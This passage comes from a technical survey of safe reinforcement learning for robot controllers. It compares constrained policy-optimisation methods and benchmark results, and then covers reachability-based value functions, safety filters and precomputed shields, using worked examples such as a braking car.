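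For systems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that SB-TRPO's expected cost converges to the lowest achievable value. If $\beta$ is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest that any controller with that cost can earn. The theorem assumes that each update solves the problem above exactly. Even then, the cost only approaches zero. A controller that starts with some chance of a violation still has some chance after any finite number of updates, for the same reason that $q$ stays positive.

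A neural network steering a robot with continuous positions and speeds falls outside this theorem, and solving the update exactly is impractical. The working algorithm computes two steps within the trust region, $\Delta_r$ with the largest predicted gain in reward and $\Delta_c$ with the largest predicted fall in cost, and mixes them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c$$

This version of the algorithm chooses the smallest $\mu$ that gives the required reduction in cost. For example, if the reward step would raise the cost by 1, the cost step would lower it by 4, and the required reduction is 3, then $\mu = 0.8$. Under a second theorem, which covers this version, a small enough step lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero, and the reward does not fall as long as $\beta$ is below 1 and the cost step is within 90° of the reward gradient. The theorem assumes exact gradients,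 but in practice the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of runs.

### Results with a zero budget

Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO and ten other methods on seven tasks with a budget of zero, using five random seeds for each method and task. For five of the tasks, the table gives the safety probability followed by the safe reward. CUP and FOCOPS compute a good constrained update and then fit the network to it. C-TRPO reshapes CPO's trust region to exclude unsafe controllers.

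| Method | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Car Goal | Swimmer speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99%, 7.5 | 79%, 0.33 | 68%, 1.6 | 66%, 1.4 | 98%, 48 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86%, 7.5 | 59%, −0.29 | 47%, 1.3 | 45%, 1.2 | 57%, 18 |
| CPO | 99%, 0.96 | 77%, −1.2 | 86%, −1.3 | 82%, −0.73 | 99%, −3.8 |
| C-TRPO | 97%, 0.54 | 83%, −1.4 | 88%, −2.2 | 89%, −1.9 | 97%, −18 |
| CUP | 75%, 7.1 | 67%, 0.12 | 15%, 0.95 | 15%, 0.93 | 90%, 34 |
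| FOCOPS | 96%, 8.1 | 66%, −0.2 | 34%, 2.2 | 27%, 1.6 | 88%, 15 |

CPO and C-TRPO were the safest methods on the two Goal tasks, but their robots did nothing useful. A robot that never moved would score 0 on Goal and have no violations unless it started in a hazard, so it would beat both methods on both scores. On Car Circle, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, as one would expect from an algorithm that spends most of its time in recovery mode. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60° to 70° from the reward gradient.

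FOCOPS earned more safe reward than SB-TRPO on Point Goal, but only a third of its runs were free of violations. SB-TRPO balances reward and safety better on these tasks, but not on every task. On the speed task for a one-legged "hopper", both methods had a safety probability of 100% and FOCOPS earned slightly more reward.

On Push and Goal, no method with a positive safe reward completed more than 79% of its runs without a violation. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18, within the usual budget of 25, but about a third of its runs contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues blame sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates. A robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets the same cost of zero as one that stays well away, so training provides little information about near misses. They recommend adding safeguards that operate while the controller runs.

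The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. Wagner and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.75$ for SB-TRPO after trying values between 0.6 and 0.9, but ran the other methods with default settings except for the budget. SB-TRPO's scores also depend on how it estimates advantages. With a learned estimate and the same $\beta$, its safe reward on Point Goal rose from 1.6 to 5.0 and its safety probability fell from 68% to 51%.

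Wagner and colleagues also retrained four of the other methods with a budget of 15. On the swimmer task, CPO's safety probability fell from 99% to 0.1% because the controller used its budget in almost every run. They conclude that a positive budget makes the easier tasks much less safe without substantially improving reward. The swimmer results support this, but the Car Circle results do not, since CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 while its safety probability fell from 99% to 54%.

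### Newer methods and a faster benchmark

Other work from 2026 keeps a positive budget and is meant to keep training within it more reliably. In CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, the strength parameter $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the excess cost that each correction is meant to remove. If the cost is 35, the budget is 25 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the target reduction is 3.

CSPO's average cost stayed within the limit of 25 on all nine tasks. On Point Goal, its reward was 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 and CPO exceeded the limit. CSPO had the highest reward among the methods within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On the half-cheetah speed task, FOCOPS had a higher reward than CSPO (2,871 versus 2,008), and both stayed within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.3$ for navigation and 0.85 for the speed tasks, so part of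 the result comes from choosing a setting for each family of tasks. They also propose a rule that sets $\alpha$ automatically from the size of the violation.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, address the way a falling multiplier lets a controller drift back over its budget. Their method works with algorithms that learn from stored experience. At each update it takes the action $u$ that the controller proposes in a state $x$, tries a handful of small random changes $\Delta u$, and picks the one that minimises

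$$\lambda_s \lVert \Delta u \rVert_1 + \max\big(0,\; Q_C(x, u+\Delta u) - d\big)$$

where $Q_C$ is a learned prediction of the total cost from that point on. (The implementation also corrects $Q_C$ for its average error.) The first term favours small changes and the second penalises a predicted cost above the budget. Training then pulls the controller towards the adjusted action. The weight on this pull grows whenever the search finds a safer action and never falls, so the pressure returns at full strength if the controller drifts back. The search runs only during training and does not alter the actions that the robot takes.

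With a budget of 25, one version of SGPC earned a reward of 25.6 on level 1 of Point Goal at an average cost of 12.6, while the matching Lagrangian method earned 20.6 at a cost of 21.3. The same version of SGPC had an average cost of 0.0 on the half-cheetah and humanoid speed tasks. When Liu and colleagues set the budget to 5, the average cost on Point Goal fell to 1.8, with a standard deviation of 5.3. That average is well within the budget, but some runs still contained violations.

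Comparisons like these need many training runs, and simulation on ordinary processors is slow. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved the whole process onto graphics processors, which made simulation 25 to 180 times faster than Safety Gymnasium at its fastest. They tested seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with a safety budget of 25 and usually ten seeds. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, which gradually increases a penalty on violations, had the highest reward in eight combinations and stayed within budget in 71%. FOCOPS had the highest reward in six and stayed within budget in 83%.

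### Where the studies agree, and why their rankings differ

In experiments by Wagner and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the best methods came closer to zero violations on speed tasks than on Goal tasks. The speed limit is the same in every run, and the robot incurs a cost as soon as it exceeds the limit, whereas the obstacles in Goal are in new places each time. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, Car Circle, which has a boundary instead of scattered obstacles, was about as safe as the speed tasks. Ji and colleagues found that costs oscillated more during training on navigation tasks, which they link to the random layouts.

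The studies also agree that improving safety usually reduces reward. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 15 reduced its reward by more than raising the budget from 25 to 35 increased it.

The rankings are much less stable. On level 1 of Point Goal with a budget of 25, CPO scored 22.6 in Belouadah and colleagues' tests and 7.1 in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues trained for only three million steps and note that CPO was still improving on several tasks when training stopped. FOCOPS was one of the best methods for navigation in CRAX, but it exceeded the budget on both Goal tasks in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison. The tasks differ too. Wagner and colleagues used level 2, and CRAX's version of Goal has more targets and denser hazards, so its scores are not comparable with Safety Gymnasium's.

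A single setting unrelated to safety can reverse how methods rank. PPO has a parameter that limits how far each update can change the controller. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of three methods on Point Push rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put those methods ahead of FOCOPS.

Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Across Tomilin et al.'s easiest level, the 95% confidence interval around a method's score was about ±40% of the average with three seeds and ±22% with five. Wagner et al., Belouadah et al. and Liu et al. all used five seeds. On Point Goal, CSPO scored 23.8 and the next-best method within budget scored 23.1, but their confidence intervals overlap.

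### How many failure-free runs are enough

A single violation is enough to disprove the claim that a controller never violates its rule. Runs without a violation can only put an upper limit on how often it does. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 0.05, which gives

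$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 failure-free runs. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and below one in a million takes about three million. If one run fails, the number of runs needed to show a rate below $p$ rises from about $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, or about 4,700 runs for 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues tested each method after training on 500 runs, 100 for each of five separately trained networks. The average cost for the half-cheetah rounds to 0.0, which could hide a violation. If there were no violations, the failure rate averaged over the five networks is below about 0.6%, but the bound for any single network is only about 3%.

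Choosing a controller because it passed every test weakens the evidence further. Suppose 20 networks each fail in 1% of runs, and an engineer tests each one 100 times. Each network has a 37% chance of passing every test, so about seven will look perfect. The engineer needs to test the chosen network again on new runs.

The result also applies only to the conditions the test runs are drawn from. Suppose a controller always crashes from one kind of starting position, which the simulator generates once in 100,000 runs. A test of 3,000 runs has only a 3% chance of including that position. If the robot encounters it every day in real use, the controller will still crash despite its low failure rate in simulation, whereas a proof covering every starting position would have to include this one.

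## Learning which states can still be rescued

A cost budget limits the total danger over a whole trajectory, but a collision takes only a moment, and keeping a safe distance the rest of the time does not offset it. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to expected costs for this reason in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and judge a trajectory by its worst moment instead.

Let $\ell(x)$ be a margin that is zero or more when state $x$ is safe and negative when it is not. For the car heading towards a wall, $\ell$ can be the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. The value of a state is the best worst-moment margin that any controller can achieve from there:

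$$V(x) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x$$

If $V(x)$ is zero or more, some controller keeps the system safe from then on. If it is negative, every controller eventually breaks the rule. The recoverable set is therefore exactly the set of states where $V(x) \ge 0$. (Many papers reverse the signs, so that a positive value means danger.)

The car does best by braking fully, and it is closest to the wall when it stops, so $V = d - v^2/10$. This is the same margin that earlier separated cars that can stop from those that cannot. $V$ is also larger for a comfortable stop than for a near miss, whereas a crash penalty of 0 or 1 is the same for both.

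### Computing the value on a grid

The worst moment of a trajectory is either now or later, which gives a recursion:

$$V(x) = \min\Big(\ell(x),\; \max_u V(x')\Big)$$

Here $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ after action $u$. If the system also faces disturbances, the controller has to plan for the worst one, and $\max_u V(x')$ becomes $\max_u \min_w V(x')$. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the theory of this game between controller and disturbance. In continuous time, with $f$ now giving the rate of change of the state, the recursion becomes a differential equation:

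$$\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V(x),\;\; \max_u \min_w \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w)\Big\} = 0$$

The first term keeps the value from exceeding the current margin. Wherever the value is below the current margin, the second term must be zero, so the best action can keep the value from falling but cannot raise it. For the car, this term is the maximum of $-v(1+u/5)$ over $u$, which is zero and is reached at full braking ($u=-5$).

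The grid method starts with $V = \ell$ at every grid point and repeatedly applies the recursion to all the points. After $k$ rounds, each point holds the best worst-moment margin achievable over the next $k$ steps. Values turn negative first at states close to the wall, then at states where the crash would come later. The calculation ends when the values stop changing. Interpolating between grid points introduces an error, but for well-behaved systems this error vanishes as the grid gets finer.

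The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. Six variables need $10^{12}$, or about four terabytes of memory at four bytes each, and halving the spacing multiplies the memory by 64. A quadrotor with twelve variables would need $10^{24}$ points. This growth is why the practical limit is five or six variables.

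### A discount that makes the value learnable

Reinforcement learning can replace the grid with a neural network that estimates $V$. After each observed step, training moves the estimate for $x$ towards the right-hand side of the recursion, using the network's own estimate for $x'$. Training needs only recorded experience, not a model of the dynamics.

The recursion has wrong solutions. Suppose the network outputs −100 for every state and every margin $\ell(x)$ is above −100. Then the smaller of $\ell(x)$ and −100 is always −100, so the recursion holds everywhere, even though these outputs mean that no state can be rescued. The grid method avoids this problem by starting from $V = \ell$, but a network starts from arbitrary values.

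Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a discounted version, the *safety Bellman equation*:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Big(\ell(x),\; \max_u V(x')\Big)$$

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends immediately, and the score is the current margin $\ell(x)$. Otherwise, the score is the smaller of the current margin and the best value available at the next step.

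The first term removes the wrong solution. For a car with a margin of 20 m and $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate of −100 everywhere gives a right-hand side of $0.01 \cdot 20 - 0.99 \cdot 100 = -98.8$, so training starts to raise the estimate. If two estimates differ by at most $e$ in any state, they differ by at most $\gamma e$ after one update of all states, because taking a maximum or minimum cannot enlarge the difference. This property, called *contraction*, ensures that the equation has only one solution and that repeated updates approach it from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 10 m shrinks to less than 10 cm after 459 updates of all states.

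### Discounting moves the boundary

The discounted value is never lower than the true value, so any states it misclassifies are unrecoverable ones labeled as recoverable. The table shows the exact solution for a car traveling at 20 m/s with one control decision per second.

| Distance to wall | True value | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 5.0 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| 38 m | −2.0 | 5.0 | −1.3 |
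| 30 m | −10.0 | −3.0 | −9.3 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the boundary is at 33 m instead of 40 m. The equation therefore classifies the car at 38 m as recoverable, though it would hit the wall at 4.5 m/s under full braking. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the boundary is at 39.3 m.

Researchers often raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training for this reason, but a larger $\gamma$ makes the learned value more sensitive to errors in the network. If the two sides of the equation differ by up to $\epsilon$, the value can be off by as much as $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A mismatch of 10 cm allows an error of 1 m when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 10 m when it is 0.99.

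Other formulations keep the boundary in place. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply the margin at time $t$ by $e^{-\lambda t}$. This factor is always positive, so it cannot turn a violation into a safe state, and they prove that the resulting update is still a contraction. But over an unlimited horizon the discounted margin of a safe trajectory shrinks to zero, so every recoverable state has a value of exactly zero, and a slight network error could make it negative.

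*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead scores states by safe arrival in a known base set, such as standing still in front of the wall. Arriving after $k$ steps without a violation scores $\beta^k$, where the discount $\beta$ is below 1, and never arriving safely scores 0. With $\beta = 0.9$, the car at 45 m scores 0.66 and the car at 38 m scores 0. Changing $\beta$ would change the first score but leave the second at 0. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) needs no discount because, like the grid method, it works backwards over a limited number of time steps.

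### A test on a humanoid robot

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, measured how often a learned value misses a doomed state. They used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, which is far too many for a grid method. They first trained a walking controller, then trained a network to predict the worst margin under that controller. They counted a state as doomed if this controller would fail from it, even if a better one might not.

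Chen and colleagues explain that the usual discounted method did badly because each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. If a robot falls 50 steps after a push, that information has to pass through 50 estimates, each with its own error. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps, averaging 100, and records the lowest margin the robot actually reached. It includes the network's estimate for the last state only some of the time, which provides the contraction that otherwise comes from discounting.

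The table gives the percentage of states that could no longer be rescued but that each method classified as safe. The last column is for a network trained directly on the outcomes of complete runs, which Chen and colleagues treat as an ideal that is rarely practical.

| Task | One-step discounted | λ-Reachability | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 60% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
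| Moving obstacles, simulated | 60% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72% | 31% | 23% |

On the real robot, even the network trained on complete runs missed at least a fifth of the doomed states. Most of the remaining error seems to arise because all the networks learned from simulated data. The labels are also imperfect, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a run would stay safe.

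### Using the value as a constraint in training

A controller that only maximised $V$ would stop the car at once and leave it there. To get useful behaviour, Yu and colleagues maximise reward subject to $V^\pi(x) \ge 0$ for every recoverable starting state, where $V^\pi$ is the worst margin under the controller being trained. This replaces the single budget of a constrained Markov decision process with one constraint per state. Each constraint needs its own multiplier, which a second network supplies. With $R^\pi(x)$ for the expected total reward from $x$, the controller maximises

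$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^\pi(x) + \lambda(x)\,V^\pi(x)\big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda(x)$ rises where $V^\pi(x)$ is negative and falls where it is positive. In an unrecoverable state, no controller can make the value positive, so the multiplier rises to a preset cap and safety outweighs reward. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to know in advance which states are recoverable.

On a system with only a position and a speed, the learned set of recoverable states closely matched the one computed on a grid. Yu and colleagues also trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle that extended outside its permitted altitude band of 0.5 to 1.5 m. The trained controller stayed within the band and followed the circle closely where it could. A rival method with a hand-designed safety function also avoided violations, but its quadrotor only flew horizontally. Early in training, however, Yu and colleagues'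 method caused more violations because it explored the boundary of the recoverable set.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify two weaknesses in this approach. First, once a severe violation is unavoidable, preventing smaller ones does not improve $V^\pi$, and nothing ensures that the system returns to safety afterwards. Second, if the dynamics are random, most states carry some risk, so a strict division into recoverable and unrecoverable states is not very useful.

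Their method, RESPO, estimates the probability $p(x)$ that even the safest controller will break the rule. The estimate is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise moves towards $\gamma\,p(x')$. With $C^\pi(x)$ for the expected total cost, the controller maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p(x))\,(R^\pi(x) - \lambda\,C^\pi(x)) - p(x)\,C^\pi(x)\big]$$

Where $p$ is near 0, this is the Lagrangian method with a budget of zero. Where $p$ is near 1, reward drops out and the controller is trained to keep the total cost low, which also encourages it to return to safety. If the learning rate for $p$ is too high, $p$ measures the risk under the current controller instead of the safest one. If it is too low, $\lambda$ may grow so large before $p$ adapts that the controller stops earning reward.

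In a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but caused over three times as many violations. In Ganai and colleagues' comparison, PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. RESPO still had violations on several tasks.

Rao and colleagues combine reward and safety in one value. Roughly, they cap the reward a plan can earn at its safety value, after scaling margins to the same units as rewards. A plan with a reward of 100 and a safety value of 2 then counts for about 2, so the controller gains little by seeking more reward at the edge of the safe set. They prove convergence for systems with finitely many states and actions. With neural networks, they report "near-zero" violations in testing.

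### Handing control to a rescue policy

Another option is to let an ordinary controller pursue reward and override it when $V$ gets too low. A *rescue policy* then chooses the action with the highest $V(x')$, which for the car means braking fully. It has to take over before the value reaches zero. The car in the earlier example decides every half second, so at 20 m/s it travels 10 m between decisions and needs a threshold of at least 10 m.

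*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a quadrotor that learned to fly this way without crashing. The safety value came from a simple model that treated the quadrotor as a point mass. The rescue policy also took over when new observations reduced confidence in that model. The safeguard was active during training, which is when Yu and colleagues' method is most dangerous.

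Both the alarm and the rescue policy can be learned. Yu and colleagues describe a 2021 method that pretrains the alarm and switches to a backup controller during training, and another that learns the backup controller using reachability. If the alarm and the rescue policy rely on the same network, an estimate that is too high delays the alarm and can also lead the rescue policy to pick the wrong action. Rao and colleagues add that switching causes jerky motion when the ordinary controller keeps pushing towards the boundary.

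### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, keep the cost budget but apply it to every run instead of the average. They add the unspent budget $z$ to the state that the controller observes. Without discounting, it changes by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - C(x_t,u_t), \qquad z_0 = d$$

While $z$ is zero or more, the controller receives its normal reward. Once $z$ is negative, it receives a large penalty $n$ at each step instead. A robot with a budget of 25 can thus behave differently when it has 20 left than when it has 2 left. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the modified task. Sootla and colleagues trained a single controller for a range of budgets by varying $d$ between runs.

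If the penalty were infinite, any controller with a finite expected penalty would stay within budget *almost surely*, meaning that any runs that exceed the budget would have a total probability of zero. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the average, but only a budget of zero rules out collisions.

Real training needs a finite penalty, which weakens the guarantee. In the shortcut example, a car with a total crash penalty of 500 would still take the shortcut. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. In their experiments, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

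Five separately trained controllers were tested on 100 runs each. Every run stayed within budget on the pendulum swing-up task, but a few exceeded it on the Safety Gym navigation tasks. The remaining budget depends only on what has already happened, so the controller has to learn from experience when a crash is coming.

### Why a learned value is not a proof

Suppose a network's estimates for the braking car are never off by more than 1 m. At 20 m/s and 39.5 m from the wall, the true value is −0.5 m, but the network may output +0.5 m. The car then counts as recoverable, although it will hit the wall at 2.2 m/s even if it brakes fully. An average error can hide such cases because most states are far from the boundary. A controller trained for reward often operates close to the boundary because the car can go fastest there.

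If the error were known to be at most 1 m in every state, an engineer could exclude all doomed states by requiring an estimate of at least 1 m. But tests on sampled states cannot establish such a bound. The car would also need a rescue policy that works from every remaining state.

One can prove safety without knowing the true value by showing that the states where the network's estimate is at least zero form an invariant set, even if the estimates are inaccurate. But the one-step condition for invariance must hold at every state in the set, and training only encourages it at the states it visits. In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) verify small value networks for simple systems.

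## Blocking unsafe actions while the controller runs

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the system executes it and changes any action it cannot confirm is safe. The network can output any action, even at the start of training, because the safety proof covers the check and the corrected action instead of the network.

### The check behind every filter

Krasowski and colleagues describe all such methods with a single *safety function*, $\varphi(x,u)$. (They write $\varphi(s,a)$, with $s$ for the state and $a$ for the action.) It equals 1 for actions that a verifier has confirmed as safe and 0 for all others, and it has to satisfy

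$$\varphi(x,u) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every possible next state } x' \text{ is safe and has some } u' \text{ with } \varphi(x',u') = 1$$

By the induction argument given earlier, a system that starts in a safe state and executes only verified actions stays in the safe set.

The condition refers to itself, so software cannot evaluate it directly. One solution is to compute in advance a set of safe states that some controller can keep the system inside, then check that every possible next state lies in that set. The other is to compute every state the system might reach if it takes the proposed action and then follows an emergency plan. The filter accepts the action if the plan stays safe and ends in a state where the system can remain, such as a standstill. If no new action passes at the next step, the system can still follow the rest of the last accepted plan.

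Take the car from earlier, 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with a decision every half second and accelerations from −5 to 5 m/s². Half a second at acceleration $u$ leaves it $35 - u/8$ metres from the wall with a speed of $20 + u/2$. It can still stop if

$$35 - \frac{u}{8} \;\ge\; \frac{(20 + u/2)^2}{10}$$

which holds for $u \le -2.42$. The verified actions are therefore those between −5 and −2.42.

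### Three ways to correct an action

Suppose the network proposes holding the current speed, $u = 0$.

*Action replacement* discards the proposed action and substitutes a verified one. The replacement can come from a backup controller, which would brake fully at −5, or from a random draw between −5 and −2.42.

*Action projection* executes the verified action closest to the proposal, here −2.42:

$$\tilde u = \arg\min_{\hat u} \lVert \hat u - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(x,\hat u) = 1$$

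Filters based on barrier functions usually work this way.

*Action masking* prevents the network from choosing an unverified action. If three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is not verified, masking sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. For continuous actions, masking can map the network's whole output range into the verified range. An output of 0 then produces an acceleration of −3.71.

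Replacement needs only one verified action in each state, while masking needs most of the verified set, which can be much harder to compute. Projection can lead to states where very few actions are permitted. After half a second at −2.42, the car is exactly on the boundary of the recoverable set, where only full braking passes the check. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row left very few permitted actions, and that small numerical errors could then make the optimisation problem unsolvable. They suggest keeping a backup controller for such cases.

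### Learning from corrected actions

Projection changes proposals of 0, 2 and 5 all to −2.42, so they earn the same reward and training gives no direct sign that 0 was closer to a safe action than 5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

The filter's effect on training depends on where it is placed. If the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, a second network that predicts future reward has to learn that all proposals above −2.42 are equivalent. If the filter is the last layer of the controller, the algorithm differentiates through it. The derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is zero for every proposal above −2.42, so those samples contribute nothing to the controller's gradient. With several action variables, the gradient loses only its component perpendicular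 to the boundary.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the controller. Adding a penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the information lost to aliasing. With suitable changes of this kind, making the filter part of the controller matched or outperformed the other arrangement on a range of tasks.

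The algorithm also has to record an action for each step, either the one the network proposed or the one the system executed. PPO assumes that its data come from the current controller, and recording the executed action breaks that assumption when the filter has replaced the network's proposal. In a quadrotor test by Krasowski and colleagues, the filter replaced 2% of actions when PPO had trained on its own proposals from a finite list of actions, and 82% when it had trained on the executed actions.

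### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor in place. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, so it has six state variables and two actions, and random disturbances of limited size act on it. All the filters for a task used the same precomputed set of safe states. They trained controllers with two versions of PPO and three other standard algorithms (TD3, SAC and DQN), using ten random seeds for each configuration.

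No controller with a filter violated the safety rule on either task. Without a filter, three of the five algorithms produced quadrotor controllers with violation rates of 94% to 96%.

The differences between filters were clearer on the quadrotor than on the pendulum. The table shows the quadrotor results averaged over the five algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better. The last two columns show results for training with a penalty whenever the filter intervened.

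| Correction | Reward | Actions changed | Reward, with penalty | Actions changed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.18 | 8% | −0.16 | 6% |
| Replacement by a backup controller | −0.23 | 20% | −0.19 | 4% |
| Projection | −0.24 | 37% | −0.21 | 24% |

Replacement did best on average, but the ranking depends on the algorithm. With continuous PPO, projection scored −0.31 and random replacement −0.39. Masking had the best result of any filter with TD3, at −0.16, and one of the worst with continuous PPO, at −0.43. Krasowski and colleagues' version of continuous masking required the permitted actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range, which can exclude many safe actions.

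*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction with three masks that work for more general convex sets. The "ray mask" moves each proposed action in a straight line towards the centre of the permitted set, so that actions on the edge of the full range land on the edge of the permitted set. Different proposals always lead to different actions, which avoids aliasing. On four tasks, including a three-dimensional quadrotor and a two-legged walker, PPO with any of the three masks learned faster and reached a higher final reward than PPO without a mask.

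*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the benchmark's finding that replacement performs best. But the benchmark covers only two low-dimensional balancing tasks, and Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on harder tasks before generalising from it.

### Computing a shield in advance

If a system has finitely many states, software can compute the safe actions for each state before training begins. The resulting lookup table is called a *shield*. Alshiekh and colleagues used one for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Krasowski and colleagues count this work among the earliest provably safe methods.

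The calculation treats control as a game against the environment. For example, suppose the car is on a grid, $d$ cells from the wall, and its speed can be 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. If the car is moving, a slippery road may carry it one cell farther. The car crashes if $d$ falls to 0 or below.

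The algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes those from which every action might leave the remaining set at the next step:

1. At speed 3, the hardest braking reduces the speed to 2, and the car may still move 3 cells. The first round therefore removes distances of 3 or less. At speed 2, it removes distances of 2 or less.
2. At speed 3 and a distance of 4 or 5, braking may leave the car 1 or 2 cells from the wall at speed 2. The first round removed those states, so the second round removes these as well.
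3. The third round removes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

The remaining states are the recoverable set for this model. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in that set. At speed 2 and a distance of 6, the car may brake or hold its speed, but it may not accelerate, because it could end up 2 cells from the wall at speed 3, which is outside the set.

Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "do not drive off until the doors have closed". An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, and software translates it into an automaton that tracks the relevant events. The automaton's state becomes part of the system's state, and the game proceeds as before. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed for checking grows exponentially with the length of the rule.

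In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the network ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random. This kind of shield makes every controller safe and never interferes with a controller that already obeys the rule.

Until recently, using a shield took expertise in formal methods and a lot of programming. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced tempestpy, a library that connects an existing shield generator to Python reinforcement learning software. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. A *pre-shield* gives the network a list of permitted actions, while a *post-shield* replaces an unsafe action after the network chooses it and so works with any learning algorithm. If the model represents only some features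 of the real task, the user also writes a function that converts each observation into a state of the model.

In one test, a robot crossed a grid while an opponent patrolled it. With a shield computed against the worst possible opponent, the robot quickly learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided capture. Without the shield, it never learned to avoid the opponent reliably. The software stores every state of the model individually, so it can handle only small state spaces.

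### When some risk is unavoidable

If a robot might slip at every step, a shield that blocks every risky action may leave it almost nothing to do. Tempestpy therefore also computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the robot takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action if the risk is within a threshold.

This threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole run. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff and has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but could move away from the edge at any time. Every step along the edge has a risk of 1%, so a shield with a 1% threshold permits all of them. The chance of falling within 100 steps is

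$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a related and widely used type of shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, does not guarantee a limit on total risk either. It also proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system with five states for which no shield can both keep every controller within the limit and leave unchanged every controller that already meets it.

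The proof uses a situation like this one. A robot arrives at one of two bridges, each with probability 0.5. At either bridge it can wait, which is safe, or cross, which destroys it. The probability of destruction must not exceed 0.5. A controller that crosses at only one of the bridges meets this limit, whichever bridge it is, but one that crosses at both always destroys the robot.

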